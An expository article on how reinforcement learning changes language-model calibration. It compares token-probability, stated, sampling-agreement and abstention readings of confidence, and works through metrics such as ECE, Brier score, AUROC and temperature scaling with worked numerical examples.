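# How reinforcement learning changes token-probability, stated and behavioral measures of language-model calibration

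## Four readings of a model's confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws the next token from that distribution, so every answer comes with probabilities. Researchers can also ask the model to state how sure it is as a number, repeat the question to see whether the answer changes, or give the model the option of not answering. They call the result of any of these methods the model's confidence. The results often differ, and further training can change one without changing another.

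### Calibration

Confidence is worth having if it matches how often the answers are right, and calibration is the name for that match. Take 100 questions on which a model is 70% confident. If 70 of its answers are right, it is calibrated on those questions. If 50 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and if 90 are right it is underconfident by the same amount. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, write the condition as

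$$P(\text{correct} \mid C = p) = p,$$

where $C$ is the confidence. Among all the answers with confidence $p$, a share $p$ should be correct, and this should hold for every value of $p$.

A model's calibration depends on how its confidence is read and on the set of questions. It can't be measured from a single answer, which is only right or wrong. The same model can be calibrated on trivia and badly overconfident on competition mathematics.

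### What each stage of training rewards

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token of existing text. This training reduces a loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss but trains the model on examples of questions with good answers. In papers on reinforcement learning, "base" often means whatever checkpoint the reinforcement learning started from. Yaldiz and colleagues, for example, use it for Qwen3 models that already write out their reasoning.

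This loss is lowest, on average, when the probability a model gives each answer matches how often that answer is right. Suppose that, among questions a model cannot tell apart, the right answer is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. If the model gives A the probability $p$ and B the rest, its average loss is $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of argument to explain why base models tend to be calibrated: if a simple adjustment of the probabilities would lower the loss, pretraining should already have found it.

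In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes a whole response without a reference text to imitate, and a second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, scores it. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) contrasts fine-tuning on examples, which updates the model token by token, with RLHF, which judges the response as a whole. The score only approximates what people want, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The score measures preference, and people may prefer a response that sounds confident whether or not it is right.

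Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the preference model with a function that compares the response with the known solution. The function gives a fixed reward if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name. If the fixed reward is 1, the model in the example above receives $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$ on average. This is highest at $p = 1$, when the model always answers A, even though A is wrong three times in ten.

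GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common algorithm for RLVR. For each question the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm turns each reward $r_i$ into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If six out of ten responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. The update makes the tokens in correct responses more likely and those in wrong responses less likely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO estimates the expected reward from the group itself, whereas older methods needed another large model to do this. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all the responses to a question succeed, or all fail, every response gets an advantage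 of zero, so the model learns nothing from that question apart from any penalty for drifting. A correct answer gets the same reward whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

### One question, ten answers

Suppose a model answers a two-option question ten times. Each time, it writes out its reasoning, called a trace, and then a final letter, A or B. Six traces lead to A and four lead to B. In every response, the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the letter it writes. When asked how sure it is, it writes "90%". It never declines to answer.

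**Token probability** gives 0.99. This is the probability of the one token that carries the answer, the simplest version of the measure and the one Yaldiz and colleagues use. Other papers use similar names for different quantities. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines sequence probability as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a paper on training a separate confidence estimator, uses the geometric mean of those probabilities. The two values can differ greatly. For a response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.98, the geometric mean is 0.98 and the product is about 0.00004.

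**Stated confidence** gives 0.9, a number the model generates as text. Models write some numbers much more often than others. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. The model used eight different values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. A stated 0.9 may therefore reflect the model's tendency to write that number as much as anything about the question. In a hybrid method called P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true, but takes the confidence from the token probability of "True" instead of a stated number.

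**Sampling agreement** gives 0.6, the share of the ten responses that reach the most common answer. The idea comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), in which Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled 40 responses per question and kept the most frequent final answer to improve accuracy. The share of responses that agree on that answer can also serve as a measure of confidence. For open-ended questions, researchers must decide which answers count as the same, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings. Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 responses per question and merge equivalent answers before counting, using a second language model when simple text matching is not enough.

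This measure has two slightly different definitions. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* scores each response by the share of samples that agree with it, so a response ending in B gets 0.4. The majority definition gives the whole question a single score of 0.6 and does not score B responses separately.

**Abstention** shows no doubt here, since the model answered on all ten attempts. Unlike the other readings, abstention is a decision, so it depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. Under these rules, answering scores better than passing on average only if $p - 2(1-p) > 0$, where $p$ is the chance of being right, so $p$ must be above two thirds. On the example question,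 a model would pass if it acted on its agreement of 0.6 but answer if it acted on its stated confidence of 0.9.

Real models are not consistent about this either. In the same study, which covered five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, 13,121 of 15,000 stated confidences were 90 or higher. At that confidence, the scoring rule favored answering every question, yet the models passed on 26.8% of them. Either the stated confidences were too high or the models ignored the scoring rule, and we can't tell which from the count alone. These are small models from a single family, so the rate may not carry over to larger ones.

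Abstention rates also vary far more across models than accuracy does. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had several models answer questions and then gave them a chance to abstain. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy ranged from 54% to 65%, while abstention ranged from 9% to 72%. Every model abstained more often when its first answer had been wrong, so abstention carries some information about correctness. But the wide range suggests that models differ in how low their confidence must be before they abstain, and a low abstention rate alone cannot show whether a model is confident or answers despite low confidence.

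### Why token probability and agreement come apart

The 0.99 and the 0.6 don't contradict each other because they are probabilities of different things. For the same reason, 0.99 can be the correct probability for A in one response and for B in another response to the same question.

Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for a reasoning trace and $a$ for an answer. A model can reach the same answer by many traces, so its overall chance of giving answer $a$ is a sum over all of them:

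$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

The first factor is the chance that the model writes trace $r$, and the second is the chance that it gives answer $a$ after writing that trace. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) uses this formula to argue that a single response is a poor guide to how much support an answer has, because it shows only one of the traces the model could have written.

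The sum covers far too many possible traces to compute directly, but sampling can estimate it. Each run draws a trace with probability $P(r \mid x)$ and then an answer with probability $P(a \mid x, r)$, so the chance that a run ends in $a$ is exactly $P(a \mid x)$, and the share of runs that end in $a$ estimates it. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes this as a Monte Carlo estimate, which approaches the true value as the number of samples grows. If the true probability is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15 with ten samples and about 0.07 with 50. Picking the most common answer also biases the estimate upward. For example, a model that is perfectly split between two answers will show an average agreement of 0.62 over ten samples.

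The final token's probability is $P(a \mid x, r)$ for the one trace the model sampled, which is the last factor of a single term in the sum. In the example, almost all of the model's uncertainty is in the first factor, that is, in whether it writes a trace that leads to A or one that leads to B. The trace has usually determined the answer by the time the model reaches the final letter. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) gives this explanation for the same effect in models that handle images as well as text.

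The token probabilities can recover the 0.6, but only if one averages the probability of A over all ten responses, including the four that ended in B, where it is about 0.01. The mean is then $(6 \times 0.99 + 4 \times 0.01)/10 = 0.598$. Averaging the probability of each response's own answer gives 0.99 again, however many samples one takes. Wang and colleagues found something similar with PaLM-540B, a large Google model from 2022. When they weighted each vote by the length-normalized probability of the whole response, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems was 74.1%, against 74.4% for a plain vote. The model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong responses, so the weights made little difference.

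The two readings must coincide in one situation, when the model answers immediately with a single token and writes no reasoning. There is then no trace to sum over, so $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability of that token. If A has probability 0.6, about six in ten samples will be A, provided that sampling is at temperature 1, which uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the more probable option, so agreement among samples then partly reflects the sampler. With two options at 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.8 produces A about 62% of the time and a temperature of 0.5 about 69%.

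No such identity links the stated number or the abstention rate to $P(a \mid x)$, though training could make either one track it.

### Which reading moved, and relative to what accuracy?

The formula also shows which probability RLVR trains the model to increase. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, Ma and colleagues write the average reward on a question as the total probability of all responses that end correctly. That total is $P(a \mid x)$ for the correct answer, which agreement also estimates when the correct answer is the most common one.

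Suppose A is correct, and training raises the share of traces that lead to A from 60% to 90%. Agreement and the chance that a single response is right both rise from 0.6 to 0.9, but the final token's probability stays at 0.99 because it had almost no room to rise. Agreement therefore shows a large increase in confidence that kept pace with accuracy, while token probability shows no change in confidence and a drop in overconfidence from 39 points to 9. Now suppose the same shift carries over to a new question where the correct answer is B. Agreement on A still rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but the chance of a right answer falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

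Ma and colleagues warn that expected calibration error, a standard summary of the gap between confidence and accuracy, can fall during reinforcement learning merely because accuracy rises.

Calibration also depends on which answer is scored for accuracy. Before training, a single response to the first question is right 60% of the time, while the majority answer is right. On a set of questions like that one, an agreement of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated for single responses but underconfident by 40 points for the majority vote, which is the answer Nakkiran and colleagues score. A claim that reinforcement learning made a model overconfident is incomplete unless it specifies which of the four readings changed and whether accuracy was measured on single responses or on the majority vote.

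## What the calibration metrics reward and miss

After choosing how to measure confidence and which answers to score, researchers still have to summarize hundreds or thousands of answers in a single number. The usual metrics measure different things, so one can improve while another gets worse on the same data.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Before reinforcement learning, it gets 50 right, and its confidence in every answer is 0.95. After training, it gets 70 right, and its confidence in every answer is 0.99. These confidences could come from any of the four readings. Expected calibration error, the most widely reported metric, improves from 0.45 to 0.29, even though the model was already badly overconfident and training made it more certain of every answer, including the wrong ones.

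### Level and ranking

Write $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, $z_i$ for its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and $n$ for the number of answers. The simplest metric is the signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i.$$

In the example, the gap falls from $0.95 - 0.50 = +0.45$ to $0.99 - 0.70 = +0.29$. A positive gap means the model is overconfident on average, but a miscalibrated model can have a gap of zero if its errors cancel, as when it is overconfident by 20 points on half the questions and underconfident by 20 on the rest.

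Expected calibration error (ECE) limits this cancellation by comparing confidence with accuracy inside groups, or bins, of answers with similar confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr|,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ answers with mean confidence $\text{conf}_m$ and accuracy $\text{acc}_m$. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 15 bins of equal width, and many later papers follow them. In the example every answer falls in the same bin, so ECE is 0.45 before training and 0.29 after. Positive calibration error (PCE) is the same sum restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Here that is the only occupied bin, so PCE is also 0.45 and then 0.29.

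All three concern the level of confidence, that is, whether the numbers are too high or too low. AUROC concerns ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

In the example, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5 both before and after, no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC to ECE because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a handful of samples takes only a few values.

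The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2.$$

It mixes level and ranking. If all the answers in each bin have exactly the same confidence, it splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2 + \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m).$$

The first part is a squared calibration error. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) calls the second a sharpness term. It is zero when every bin contains only right answers or only wrong ones, so that confidence separates the two. Before training the score is $0.45^2 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.4525$, and afterwards it is $0.29^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.2941$. With a single bin, the second part depends only on accuracy, so it fell from 0.25 to 0.21 although confidence separates right from wrong answers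 no better than before.

Two variations on the trained model show that confidence can be right in level but useless for ranking, or the reverse. If the model gives 0.70 to every answer, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.21, but its AUROC is still 0.5 because the confidence can't be used to pick out the 30 mistakes. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to state calibrated confidence, gives this as the reason not to report ECE alone. If the model instead gives 0.99 to its right answers and 0.98 to its wrong ones, AUROC is a perfect 1.0, while ECE stays near 0.29 with the usual 15 bins and the Brier score improves only to 0.288. This second model is better for deciding which answers to check by hand, but the first is better for someone who takes each number at face value.

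### Why ECE fell while confidence rose

Training changed both accuracy and confidence, and the last column below separates the two by keeping confidence at its old value.

| | Before | After | After, had confidence stayed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean confidence | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Signed gap | +0.45 | +0.29 | +0.25 |
| ECE | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| PCE | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
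| Brier score | 0.4525 | 0.2941 | 0.2725 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The extra correct answers lowered ECE by 0.20 and the extra confidence raised it by 0.04, but ECE shows only the net drop of 0.16. PCE drops by the same amount, so restricting the sum to overconfident bins does not remove the effect of accuracy. This also happens in real training runs. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the drop in ECE they saw after GRPO largely to better accuracy.

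Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the general formulas for a model that assigns the same confidence $q$ to every answer. Each right answer contributes $(1-q)^2$ to the Brier score and each wrong one $q^2$, so

$$\text{ECE} = |q - \text{acc}|, \qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + \text{acc}\,(1 - 2q).$$

If $q$ is above one half, the Brier score falls as accuracy rises. So does ECE, as long as the model is overconfident.

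Training made the model less overconfident if we measure the difference between actual and expected mistakes, but more overconfident if we measure their ratio. Before training, the model's confidence of 0.95 implied 5 mistakes in 100 answers, and it made 50. Afterwards, its confidence implied 1 mistake, and it made 30. The difference therefore fell by about a third, from 45 to 29, while the ratio tripled, from 10 to 30. The difference matters to someone counting unexpected errors, while the ratio matters more to someone who accepts an answer unchecked only if its chance of error is below 1%.

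Guo and colleagues noticed that their two datasets with ECE below 1%, far lower than the rest, were also easy, with error rates of 2% and 3%. Relative to the error rate, ECE on these two datasets was in line with the others.

### Checks on published tables

Setting $q = 1$ in the formulas gives the results for a model that always reports 100%:

$$\text{ECE} = \text{Brier} = 1 - \text{acc}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = 0.5.$$

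If a results table comes close to this pattern, the model's confidence has probably saturated, and ECE adds little information beyond accuracy. The trained model comes close, with an ECE of 0.29 and a Brier score of 0.294 against an error rate of 0.30. On an easy benchmark, saturated confidence can look like good calibration. A model that is right 97% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.03. For this reason, *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that ECE can be deceptively low when accuracy is high.

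Two more checks follow from the definitions. Let $O$ be the total that overconfident bins contribute to ECE and $U$ the total from underconfident bins. Then

$$\text{ECE} = O + U, \qquad G = O - U, \qquad \text{PCE} = O.$$

Neither $O$ nor $U$ can be negative, so ECE is at least the absolute value of the signed gap, and PCE is never larger than ECE. Adding the first two equations gives $\text{PCE} = (\text{ECE} + G)/2$. These relations hold for any choice of bins, as long as all the metrics use the same answers and bins. They also hold after averaging over datasets, if every metric gets the same weights.

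If a paper reports 60% accuracy, 90% mean confidence and an ECE of 0.20, at least one number is wrong or the numbers come from different samples, because ECE must be at least the 0.30 gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The average token-probability results that Ma and colleagues report after GRPO fail the second check. Their formulas cannot produce both an ECE of 0.248 and a PCE of 0.362 from the same data.

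### Bins and sample size

ECE depends on how the analyst bins the answers. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that neural networks are usually very confident, so with equal-width bins, the top one or two hold most of the answers. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel inside a bin. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.91 and gets all of them right, then gives another 50 with confidence 0.99 and gets 45 right. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 answers fall between 0.9 and 1.0, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two sets fall into separate bins, one underconfident by 9 points and the other overconfident by 9 points, so ECE is 0.09. The model also tends to be more confident when it is wrong (AUROC is 0.24), since all five mistakes are among the answers it gave 0.99.

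Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the calibration error measured by binning never exceeds the true error. They tested this on an ImageNet classifier they had recalibrated, using 25,000 images to measure the remaining error. With 15 bins the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

With limited data, more bins create the opposite problem by inflating ECE. A bin with ten answers and a true accuracy of 0.7 will often contain six or eight right answers, and ECE counts the discrepancy as miscalibration in either direction. Suppose the model that gives 0.70 to everything and gets 70 of 100 right has confidences that differ by meaningless amounts in the fourth decimal place. If the analyst sorts the answers by confidence and splits them into ten bins of ten, ECE will average about 0.11, although the model is as well calibrated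 as it could be. With 1,000 answers in ten bins, it would average about 0.035. This inflation matters for competition mathematics, where a benchmark may have only 30 questions. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the expected noise. The number of answers it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the standard estimator needs a number proportional to the number of bins.

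Equal-size bins each hold the same number of answers. Nixon and colleagues ranked several recalibration methods using between 10 and 50 bins, and the ranking was much steadier with equal-size bins. Yaldiz and colleagues also use them and still call the result ECE, so readers can't tell from the name which bins a paper used. Equal-size bins work less well for stated confidence. When half the answers have a stated confidence of exactly 95%, some bin boundaries fall among tied answers, and the result can depend on the order in which those answers are stored.

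Bins have another defect, which Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, set out to remove: a tiny change in confidence can change ECE drastically. If the model that always gives 0.70 gave 0.7001 to its right answers and 0.6999 to its wrong ones, its ECE would jump from 0 to 0.42 under any scheme that put the two values in different bins. Their SmoothECE replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences:

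$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(z_i - c_i)\right| dt,$$

where $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, folded back at 0 and 1 so that no weight leaves the interval. A wider curve gives a smaller value. The method sets the width equal to the resulting error, a value that, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains, a simple search can find. The analyst therefore has nothing to tune.

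SmoothECE is at most the true ECE and, because the weights for each answer add up to 1, at least the absolute signed gap. In the running example these two bounds are equal, so SmoothECE is 0.45 before training and 0.29 after, and better smoothing does not remove the effect of accuracy.

### What temperature scaling can repair

Overconfidence in the level is often easy to fix after training. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made popular, divides the model's raw scores for the options by a number $T$ before converting them into probabilities. With two options, a confidence $c$ becomes

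$$c' = \frac{c^{1/T}}{c^{1/T} + (1-c)^{1/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls confidence toward one half. This is the same operation as changing the sampling temperature, but here it changes only the reported confidence, not the model's answers. The analyst picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on a separate set of questions with known answers. Guo and colleagues reduced a 110-layer image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% by adjusting only $T$. Another option, described in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), is to choose the $T$ that makes mean confidence equal accuracy. This sets the signed gap to zero on the questions used to choose $T$, though not necessarily ECE.

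If the invented questions have two options, a temperature of about 5.4 turns the trained model's 0.99 into 0.70. ECE drops from 0.29 to 0, and the Brier score drops from 0.294 to 0.21. AUROC stays at 0.5 because all the answers still tie. Rescaling a single number never changes the order of the answers, so it cannot add information that the confidence lacks. Questions with three or more options are a small exception, because the rescaled top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. Two questions with top probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48 can swap places if the first has one likely alternative and the second has several unlikely ones.

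The repair also depends on the questions used to fit it. Suppose the model gives 0.99 to every answer on a harder set too, but only 40% are right. The same temperature again lowers 0.99 to 0.70, so the model is still overconfident by 30 points.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports results both with and without temperature scaling, because differences in models' overall confidence can hide other trends. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that log-likelihood, the negative of log loss, is comparable between models only when each is set to its best temperature. In one of their ImageNet tests, averaging predictions over altered copies of each image worsened an ensemble's log-likelihood without temperature scaling but improved it with scaling.

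In a study of reinforcement learning, temperature-scaling both checkpoints would erase the shift in overall confidence that the study set out to measure. In the example, each state has an ECE of 0 at its best temperature (for the starting model, half of whose answers are wrong, that temperature approaches infinity). The scaled comparison can still show whether training also destroyed information about which answers are right, because fitting a single temperature corrects a shift in overall confidence but doesn't restore lost information.

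### Comparing checkpoints of different accuracy

Reinforcement learning usually raises accuracy, so most before-and-after comparisons of ECE mix changes in accuracy with changes in calibration. Yang and colleagues compared small models with large ones, and thinking modes with non-thinking modes. Across 40 comparisons, differences in ECE and differences in accuracy had a correlation of −0.67. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that within individual reasoning models, too, the ECE of stated confidence was worse when accuracy was lower. The correlations ranged from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini. A model whose confidence barely changes between easy and hard questions will produce this pattern.

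Using the same questions for both checkpoints rules out a difference in difficulty, but the two checkpoints still get different questions right. Yang and colleagues propose keeping only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Suppose training corrected 20 answers in the example and spoiled none. Both checkpoints answer 50 of the remaining 80 questions correctly, an accuracy of 0.625. On these 80, ECE *rises* from 0.325 to 0.365.

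Their second method keeps all the questions and reweights the more accurate model's answers so that its accuracy matches the other model's. Lowering the trained model's accuracy from 70% to 50% means giving each right answer a weight of $0.5/0.7 \approx 0.71$ and each wrong one a weight of $0.5/0.3 \approx 1.67$. Its ECE is then 0.49, compared with 0.45 for the model before training. Both methods reverse the ranking given by the raw metric. Yang and colleagues often found such reversals, using either ECE or the Brier score, for stated confidence, P(True) and sampling agreement.

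Neither method measures calibration in the ordinary sense, however. Suppose the model had been perfectly calibrated throughout, giving 0.50 to every answer before training and 0.70 after. Raw ECE is 0 both times. Reweighting the trained model to 50% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.20, even though its confidence rose exactly as much as its accuracy. On the questions with the same outcome both times, the model looks miscalibrated by 0.125 before training and 0.075 after. Matching accuracy is a good way to find out whether confidence rose on answers whose correctness did not change, but it doesn't measure whether confidence rose more than the new accuracy justified, as raw ECE and the signed gap do.

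Keeping only shared outcomes also discards the 20 questions on which training changed the outcome, and these may not resemble the rest. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the method kept a median of 78% of the questions and as few as 55%. Their third method has both models rate the same pool of candidate answers. This holds both the questions and the answers constant, but it tests how a model judges a given answer, which may differ from its confidence in an answer it has just produced.

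Ashukha and colleagues argue that AUROC scores are not comparable between models, even though accuracy does not enter the formula, because each model makes its own mistakes and detecting them is a different task for each model. Suppose that a model answers 50 of 100 questions wrong before training, with a confidence of 0.60 on 20 of the wrong answers and 0.95 on all the other answers. Its AUROC would be 0.7. If training corrected exactly those 20 answers and raised their confidence to 0.95, AUROC would fall to 0.5 because the easily detected mistakes would be gone, although nothing had changed on the other 80 questions.

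*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) disputes the claim that AUROC favors less accurate models. Across 484 image classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03. This is good evidence that AUROC has no such general bias, at least for images. But it doesn't answer the objection from Ashukha and colleagues, because AUROC can be uncorrelated with accuracy across hundreds of models and still shift in either direction between two particular checkpoints.

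Some papers use excess-AURC instead. To compute it, they rank the answers by confidence, average the error rate above each possible cutoff, and subtract the result for a perfect ranking with the same number of errors. In the running example, the score still depends on accuracy, although *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the subtraction as removing accuracy by construction. Confidence is uninformative both before and after training, yet excess-AURC improves from about 0.34 to 0.25 because there are fewer errors for a random ranking to misplace.

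Reporting accuracy, mean confidence on right answers and mean confidence on wrong answers separately avoids much of this problem. In the example, both means rise from 0.95 to 0.99, a change that ECE hides. The signed gap can be calculated from the three numbers. The mean for wrong answers still covers 50 questions before training and 30 after, so it could rise because training corrected the mistakes the model was least confident about. Averaging over only the 30 questions that were wrong both times removes this effect, as long as enough of them remain for a useful mean.

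## Confidence read from answer probabilities

Reading confidence from answer probabilities takes the least extra computation of the four methods, because a language model already computes token probabilities when it generates an answer. Researchers turn these into confidence scores in several ways. Some scores are probabilities, so they can be compared with accuracy. Others only rank answers, so overconfidence isn't defined for them.

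### From one letter to a whole trace

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. The model sees the lettered options, and its confidence is the probability of the letter it picks, often rescaled so that the letters' probabilities add up to 1. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated in this format on a wide range of questions. The model has to see the options first because otherwise it divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

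When an answer spans several tokens, their probabilities have to be combined into one confidence score. Suppose a model writes a three-digit number whose digits have probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.55. The product is 0.54, the geometric mean is 0.81 and the minimum is 0.55. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the minimum, because one wrong digit makes a numerical answer wrong, and argues that a mean or a product can hide a single uncertain token. This is true of the mean, but not of the product, which can never exceed its smallest factor. However, the product shrinks as answers get longer, and it measures the probability of only one wording of the answer.

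The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model writes exactly this string. Their geometric mean and minimum also lie between 0 and 1, but neither is the probability that the model gives the answer. Researchers can still calculate ECE for these measures, but a high ECE may come from the formula rather than the model. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that standard ways of converting token log-probabilities into confidence gave values above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right, and attributes the narrow range partly to the conversion.

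P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when it judges its own answer. It avoids the problem of answer length because the model always chooses between the same two options. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples improved its calibration considerably.

For long reasoning traces, many researchers use a score that is not a probability at all. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, define the confidence at position $t$ as

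$$c_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(j)},$$

where $p_t^{(1)}, \dots, p_t^{(k)}$ are the probabilities of the $k$ most likely next tokens. The minus sign makes the formula look like a measure of uncertainty, but it works the other way. With $k = 2$, two tokens at 0.5 each give a score of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. The score therefore measures how concentrated the distribution is. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out that this differs from the likelihood of the token the model actually sampled. If the model happened to draw the token with probability 0.01, the score would still be 2.31.

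With $k = 20$, a common choice, the score is always at least $\log 20 \approx 3.0$, so ECE, which requires confidences between 0 and 1, cannot be applied to it directly. An analyst could fit a curve that converts the score into a probability, but the resulting ECE would depend on the curve as much as on the model.

A trace's score can be the average of $c_t$ over all its tokens, the average over its last 2,048 tokens, or the lowest average from a sliding window. The DeepConf method from *Deep Think with Confidence* discards low-scoring traces before taking a majority vote. On a set of 30 contest problems, keeping the 10% of traces with the most confident endings raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-8B, a small reasoning model, from 69.6% to 83.9%. The same filter lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%.

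| Score | Event it gives the probability of | Can ECE judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter, answered directly | The model gives this answer | Yes |
| Option letter after reasoning | The model writes this letter after this trace | Yes, but for this trace only |
| Product over answer tokens | The model writes exactly this string | Yes, but long answers and alternative wordings lower it |
| Geometric mean or minimum | None that covers the whole answer | Only as an arbitrary score from 0 to 1 |
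| P(True) | The model labels the answer true | Yes |
| Top-$k$ concentration | None | No, it only ranks |

### Option letters before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots calibration for the pretrained and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model's probabilities for the option letters generally matched how often those options were right. The match was much worse after post-training, which "hurts calibration significantly", according to the caption. The plots include the probabilities of all four letters for each question, not just the letter the model would choose.

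A change in accuracy probably doesn't explain the difference, because the pretrained and RLHF models did equally well on average on a separate set of multiple-choice exams. But OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of post-training.

Kadavath and colleagues had already found a similar problem in a brief side experiment on a version of their model that RLHF had trained to be helpful and harmless. The model's option probabilities looked very miscalibrated, but temperature scaling with $T = 2.5$ largely fixed them on three evaluations. With two options, that temperature turns 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.90 into 0.71. Since the same temperature worked on all three evaluations, RLHF seems to have sharpened the probabilities by a similar amount on each, without losing much of the information in them.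 Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that temperature scaling can't repair.

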